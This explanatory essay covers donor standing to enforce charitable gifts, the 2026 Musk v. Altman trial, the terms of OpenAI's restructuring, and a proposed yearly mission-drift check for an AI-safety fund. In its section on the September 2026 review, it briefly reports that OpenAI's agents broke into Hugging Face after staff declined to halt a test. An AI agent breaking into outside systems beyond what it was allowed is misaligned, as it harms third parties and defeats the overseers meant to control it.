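The beneficiaries of a family trust can sue a trustee who takes their money, but a charity's beneficiary is the public. The law therefore made the state attorney general the public's representative, and for a long time almost nobody else could sue. In her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (reprinted by FindLaw), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers traced how California loosened this rule. In 1964 the state's supreme court let a few trustees of a medical college sue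 the others, partly because the attorney general couldn't police every charity alone. In 2005 an appeals court let a donor who had endowed a professorship in heart and chest surgery sue UCLA for failing to hire a qualified surgeon.

| Who | When they can sue | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | Always | Few staff, and voters to please |
| A trustee, against the other trustees | Almost always | Has to be on the board already |
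| The founder of a charitable trust | In states with the Uniform Trust Code, and some others | The right may end at death |
| A donor to a charitable corporation | Depends on the state and the gift's terms | Often loses before the facts come up |
| Someone named in the gift agreement | If the court honours the term | Needs money for lawyers |
| Someone with a "special interest" | If the judge finds one | The Barnes students failed this test |
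| Any other member of the public | Almost never | |

The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that more than thirty states have adopted in some form, lets the founder of a charitable trust sue to enforce it. The code covers only trusts, so it doesn't help a founder who chose a corporation or a donor-advised fund. New York and California haven't adopted it, so founders there have to rely on earlier court decisions.

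Attorneys general have the widest powers but very few people to use them. A 2016 survey by the Urban Institute and Columbia Law School counted about 355 full-time staff overseeing charities across all the states. Most attorneys general are also elected. In 2002 the trust behind the Hershey school for orphans decided to sell its controlling stake in the chocolate company, which made up more than half of its wealth. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to block the sale because he feared for local jobs. The trustees gave up, and the trust kept its concentrated holding.

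### Two families who sued

R. Brinkley Smithers promised a New York hospital $10 million in 1971 for an alcoholism treatment centre. Part of it bought a building on East 93rd Street. He died in 1994, and the next year the hospital announced that it would sell the building. His widow, Adele, found that the hospital had also been moving the centre's endowment into its general budget. The attorney general made the hospital return nearly $5 million, but not the income the endowment had lost.

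In 1998 the attorney general accepted a deal in which the hospital would put only $1 million from the sale into the endowment. The building sold for about $15 million. Mrs Smithers sued, and the first judge ruled that she had no standing. An appeals court reversed this in 2001, in *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt*, because an attorney general with many other concerns may not care about a gift as the donor's estate does. By then she had spent six years on the dispute and won only the right to argue her case. Connecticut's highest court had refused a donor the same right in 1997, after a university closed the nursing programme that the donor's scholarships were for.

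*Robertson v. Princeton* shows how much a case can cost when the family already has standing. In 1961 Charles and Marie Robertson gave $35 million to train Princeton graduate students for government careers. The money went into a separate foundation, where Princeton chose four directors and the family three. Their children sued in 2002, complaining that few graduates went into government and that Princeton had used the money for other things. The case settled in December 2008, just before trial.

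Under the settlement, the Robertsons recovered $40 million in legal costs and got $50 million for a new foundation with the same purpose. Princeton kept the rest of the endowment, which had been worth about $900 million earlier that year, and the joint board was dissolved. After six years, the family had secured under 6% of the money for the parents' purpose, with a legal bill almost as large as the sum it secured. Princeton spent roughly as much on its own lawyers.

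### OpenAI's first donors

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015 to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. Its founding certificate stated that the technology would benefit the public and that the corporation was not organised for private gain. In the certificate, OpenAI also promised to release technology as open source, but only "when applicable", which left the decision to the board.

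Musk was one of OpenAI's largest early donors. The January 2026 ruling puts his gifts at about $38 million, including $12.7 million of office rent, while other accounts say $44 million. In 2017 the founders concluded that building artificial general intelligence would take more money than donors would give. Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, and the others leaned towards a for-profit affiliate. That September Musk told them he would stop paying unless they committed to staying a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Brockman gave similar assurances, but his private notes from that November show that he wanted a for-profit and worried that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him".

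Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and kept paying the rent until September 2020. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary, which could pay investors returns up to a cap. It then moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property into the subsidiary. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. Microsoft's technology chief had wondered in 2018 whether OpenAI's big donors knew about these plans.

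OpenAI's board approved these steps openly, and newspapers covered them. The change was adaptation if the board was free to make that choice, but it may have been a years-long breach of trust if Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust with its own terms.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued in state court in February 2024, then moved to federal court that August. His main claim was breach of charitable trust. In California, a charitable trust requires property, a charitable purpose, and a donor who intends to create the trust. Musk argued that he had given his money on the conditions that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit.

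OpenAI argued that Musk had never identified a specific purpose for his gifts. Musk had no written gift agreement, and OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption mentioned no agreement with him. In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring because she thought the existence of a trust was "a toss-up", Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract can't stop a nonprofit from converting.

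The promises Musk received in 2017 help his case less than they first seem to. He made most of his gifts before he received them, and paid just under $10 million, about a quarter of the total, after he left the board. A promise made in September 2017 could hardly have persuaded him to give money in 2016. But his lawyers also relied on the founding documents, which existed from the start.

OpenAI also argued that Musk had no standing. He had given partly through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity, and he knew the sponsors would own the money. The judge let him sue anyway. She relied on the California cases and on the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, an influential summary of American law that lists the founder of a charitable trust among those who may enforce it. She also held that giving through an intermediary didn't end his right to sue, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI,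 Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Other courts don't have to follow her on either point.

The trial began in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Altman and Brockman told the jury that Musk had demanded control, stopped paying when he didn't get it, and sued only after he had started a competitor, xAI. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared the for-profit to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos. A damages expert attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's gifts, about 3,500 times what he gave.

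Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jury took less than two hours on 18 May to find that Musk had sued too late, so it never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned that mission. The limit for the trust claim was three years, so anything he knew, or should have known, before August 2021 counted against him. Altman had sent him a draft of the for-profit's terms in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and Musk hadn't replied to either. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

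Musk answered that the breach wasn't complete until the 2023 investment removed the caps on profit, or at least that he didn't know of it until then. He had some support for the second claim, because the judge found no evidence that Altman had told him how high the cap was or that nearly all of the nonprofit's assets had moved. But his 2020 comment is hard to reconcile with that claim.

The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day and dismissed the claims. She saw substantial evidence for the finding (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), which will make an appeal harder. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). That court often takes more than a year to decide a civil appeal,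 so the judgment will probably stand well into 2027 whatever he files.

The case therefore didn't settle whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether OpenAI broke its terms, or what a court could have ordered if it had. No appeals court has ruled on whether a donor can sue over money that passed through a donor-advised fund.

Time limits on lawsuits make it hard to challenge a charity that changes in small steps. The first step looks too minor to sue over, and by the time the change is obvious, it may be too late to sue over that step. The example fund's gift agreement should say that the time limit starts only when the trustees send the protector a written report that discloses the spending. Courts don't always accept such terms, so the protector should still act within three years of the first suspicion.

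### What the attorneys general got

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could object to OpenAI's plan to restructure, and they used that power to bargain without going to trial. In October 2025 OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider the public as well as shareholders. The board decides how to weigh the two (Claims Journal, 2026). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time, and rights to more shares.

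The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these terms, among others:

- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds.
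- Within a year, at least one foundation director besides the committee's chair must sit on the foundation's board alone.
- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. (Delaware law by itself requires only a statement to shareholders every two years.)
- The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or of the company's mission, and must pay for any experts the attorney general hires to review it.

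Outsiders have no right to enforce any of this, and there is no minimum payout. The foundation keeps its powers only while it holds a special class of shares. Its own board decides whether to give up those shares, and most of that board also sits on the company's board.

Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that had opposed the restructuring, called the result "a substantial improvement" on the company's first proposal but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission (*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025). That seems fair. A donor who had spent heavily on a lawsuit might well have accepted these terms as a settlement.

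### The September 2026 check

Eleven months later, Not For Private Gain (2026) went through the agreements term by term and rated OpenAI on twenty of them.

| Rating | Terms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The foundation still holds its special shares; the safety committee has delayed releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | The foundation's approval of major changes; regular meetings with the attorney general |
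| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Putting the mission first on safety; staff for the foundation; independent directors |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 | Committees of independent directors; the second separate director; the yearly report |

The group could confirm only five of the twenty from public information. It had seen no sign that another eight were breached, but this is weak evidence because the relevant documents and meetings are private.

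The group's main worry was oversight. Nine of the foundation's ten directors at the time were also directors of the company. The foundation had no chief executive, and there was no public sign that the safety committee, whose members work part-time, had staff to help it. The group thought oversight mattered more after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to a test in late June and advised that there was no need to stop it.

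The group also thought the foundation was spending too slowly. In March the foundation had planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year. That minimum is about 0.5% of its assets, which the group valued at nearly $200 billion, while a private foundation must pay out 5%. The valuation is rough. If the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March was all new shares, the foundation's stake fell from 26% to about 22%, worth $190 billion at the new price. To spend much more, the foundation would have to sell shares in an unlisted company. Still, the group's complaint has some force, because Altman says he expects AGI inside the company by the end of the year.

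OpenAI can answer some of this. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified at the Musk trial that it had formally asked to delay two models and that nobody had pushed back. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the foundation as a grantmaking organisation and the company as the part that ensures safety. That division of labour is reasonable, but it doesn't fit well with a memorandum that puts the safety committee inside the foundation. The OpenAI Foundation presents its work as using AI to solve hard problems while preparing for the risks of AI, and Not For Private Gain accepted that its grant programmes fit the mission. The foundation had also approved its $1 billion by early December, well before the year was up.

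On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the foundation's board but not the company's. *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company, called this the bare minimum because nine of eleven directors still sit on both boards. It also notes that California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face break-in and that the Federal Trade Commission demanded safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

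OpenAI's first mission report was due around the end of October. It had published none by September, and if one has appeared since, it has attracted little notice. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) shows what such a report could contain. Anthropic assesses itself against five goals it set, and the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust add their own commentary. A company that grades itself on goals it chose will probably rate itself well, so the trustees' commentary is the most important part.

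Outsiders can easily check changes in wording, but these can mislead. Gioino (2026) reported that OpenAI removed all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured, which sounds like drift. But Not For Private Gain, a critic of the company, rated the mission as unchanged since the restructuring. A charity may describe its mission differently in its tax return and its founding certificate, and the certificate is what binds the directors. The example fund's protector should compare the legal text first, then look at where the money went.

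### A yearly drift check for the example fund

Each spring, the protector could use the previous year's files to check what the grants were for, how much the fund spent, what it cost to run, and which staff moved to or from AI companies.

Classifying the grants takes the most work. Two readers who don't work for the fund separately read each grant's application, without the name of the person who approved it, and decide whether the grant is meant to reduce one of the harms in the current rank of the purpose clause. A reader who says yes has to explain in one sentence how the grant would reduce that harm.

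Agreement between readers can look better than it is. Suppose the fund made 80 grants. Both readers put 66 inside the purpose, both put 4 outside, and they disagree about 10. They agree on 88% of grants. But one reader put 90% of grants inside and the other 87.5%, so they would have agreed on this share by chance:

0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.80

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, removes the chance agreement:

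(0.875 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.38

Researchers usually want a score of at least 0.6. A score of 0.38 means the readers understand the clause differently. They should discuss the ten disputed grants, write down what they decide, and let a third reader settle any they still disagree on. At two hours a grant and $150 an hour, two readers would cost about $48,000, which the protector's $500,000 a year can easily cover.

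The fund's running costs come out of the same $82 million a year as its grants. If running costs are 8% of that, about $75 million is left to give away.

| Measure | Expected | Warning line |
|---|---|---|
| Grant money outside the purpose | About 2% | Above 6% |
| Total spending | $82m | Below $70m or above $94m |
| Running costs, as a share of spending | 8% | Above 10% |
| Grant investigators moving to or from AI companies | About 1 a year | 3 or more |

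Any of these can cross its line by chance. If staff moves come at random and average one a year, three or more will happen in 8% of years. Suppose a healthy fund crosses each line about one year in twenty. A rule that required an outside review after any single warning would trigger a review in 19% of years, and would almost certainly produce a false alarm before the fund closes in 2041. If the rule required two warnings in the same year, the chance of a false alarm would fall to 1.4% a year, or 19% over fifteen years.

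The trouble with yearly lines is that trustees can stay just under them forever. The check therefore also keeps a running total for grants outside the purpose, a method that factories use to spot a machine slipping out of adjustment. Each year the protector takes last year's total, adds the percentage of grant money outside the purpose, and subtracts 3. If the result is negative, the total goes back to zero:

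new total = max(0, old total + percentage outside − 3)

A review starts when the total goes above 7, whatever the other measures show. Here are four invented years:

| | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant money outside the purpose | 2% | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| In dollars | $1.5m | $3.8m | $4.5m | $4.5m |
| Running total | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Total spending | $81m | $83m | $82m | $82m |
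| Running costs | 8% | 8% | 9% | 9% |
| Staff moves | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

No measure crosses its yearly threshold, and spending outside the purpose stays well below the 10% at which the fund could lose its money under the gift-over. But by the end of 2032, the fund has spent $14.3 million on work such as AI tutors for schools and faster drug discovery. This is mission drift, because the trustees never voted to change the purpose, and the running total shows it.

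The protector then hires a reviewer with no ties to the fund or to an AI company. The reviewer spends two weeks on the files and either closes the matter or starts a full review, which should take no more than three months. The trustees then have 60 days to reply, and the fund publishes the review and the reply. If the reviewer finds drift and the trustees continue anyway, the protector can ask a court to stop them, because a grant outside the purpose is a breach of trust even below 10%.

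### What a false alarm looks like

Suppose the fund plans to pay a $20 million grant in December 2033, but the recipient's lawyers need three more weeks and the money goes out in January.

| | 2033 | 2034 | Both years together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $62m | $102m | $82m a year |
| Running costs | $6.6m | $6.6m | $6.6m a year |
| Running costs, as a share of spending | 11% | 6.5% | 8% |

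The fund crosses two warning lines in 2033, which triggers a review, and a third in 2034, when spending goes above $94 million. The 1.4% figure is too low because it treats the measures as independent, while all three warnings have the same cause. The reviewer can settle the matter with one bank statement and the two-year average.

Trustees who had drifted would also have an explanation for a warning like this, so it is better to start the review without waiting for one and to keep the first stage short and cheap, at perhaps $20,000. Trustees might also rush out grants in December to avoid a warning, so the protector should tell them plainly that a late grant will not count against them.

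The readers can cause a false alarm too, because both they and ideas of what counts as reducing catastrophic risk will change over fifteen years. Each year the protector should mix the same 20 old grants, unmarked, in with the new ones. If the readers put one of the 20 outside the purpose in 2027 and four in 2033, they have become stricter, and the protector should have the new grants read again before adding anything to the running total.

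The check will miss a fund whose grants all fit the purpose but whose staff avoid anything that might annoy AI companies. To catch this, the readers should also review about 20 refused applications a year. If strong proposals to investigate AI companies keep appearing among them, the protector should ask why, even if every measure is normal.

### Paying for a fight

The protector's separate trust holds $10 million, a quarter of what the Robertsons' lawyers cost. Trustees with several hundred million dollars could outspend it. To narrow this gap, the gift agreement can require the fund to pay the protector's reasonable costs whenever a court finds a breach, and forbid the trustees to spend more of the fund's money on a dispute than the protector has spent. A lawyer should check that a court would enforce the second term, since it limits how trustees can defend the fund. Some states also allow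 a trust document to send disputes to a private arbitrator, which is usually faster than going to court.

The protector should send the results of its yearly check to the state attorney general whether or not it finds a problem. The office may not read them for years. But if the protector later needs help, the attorney general, who doesn't have to prove standing, will already have a dated record of what the fund did with its money.
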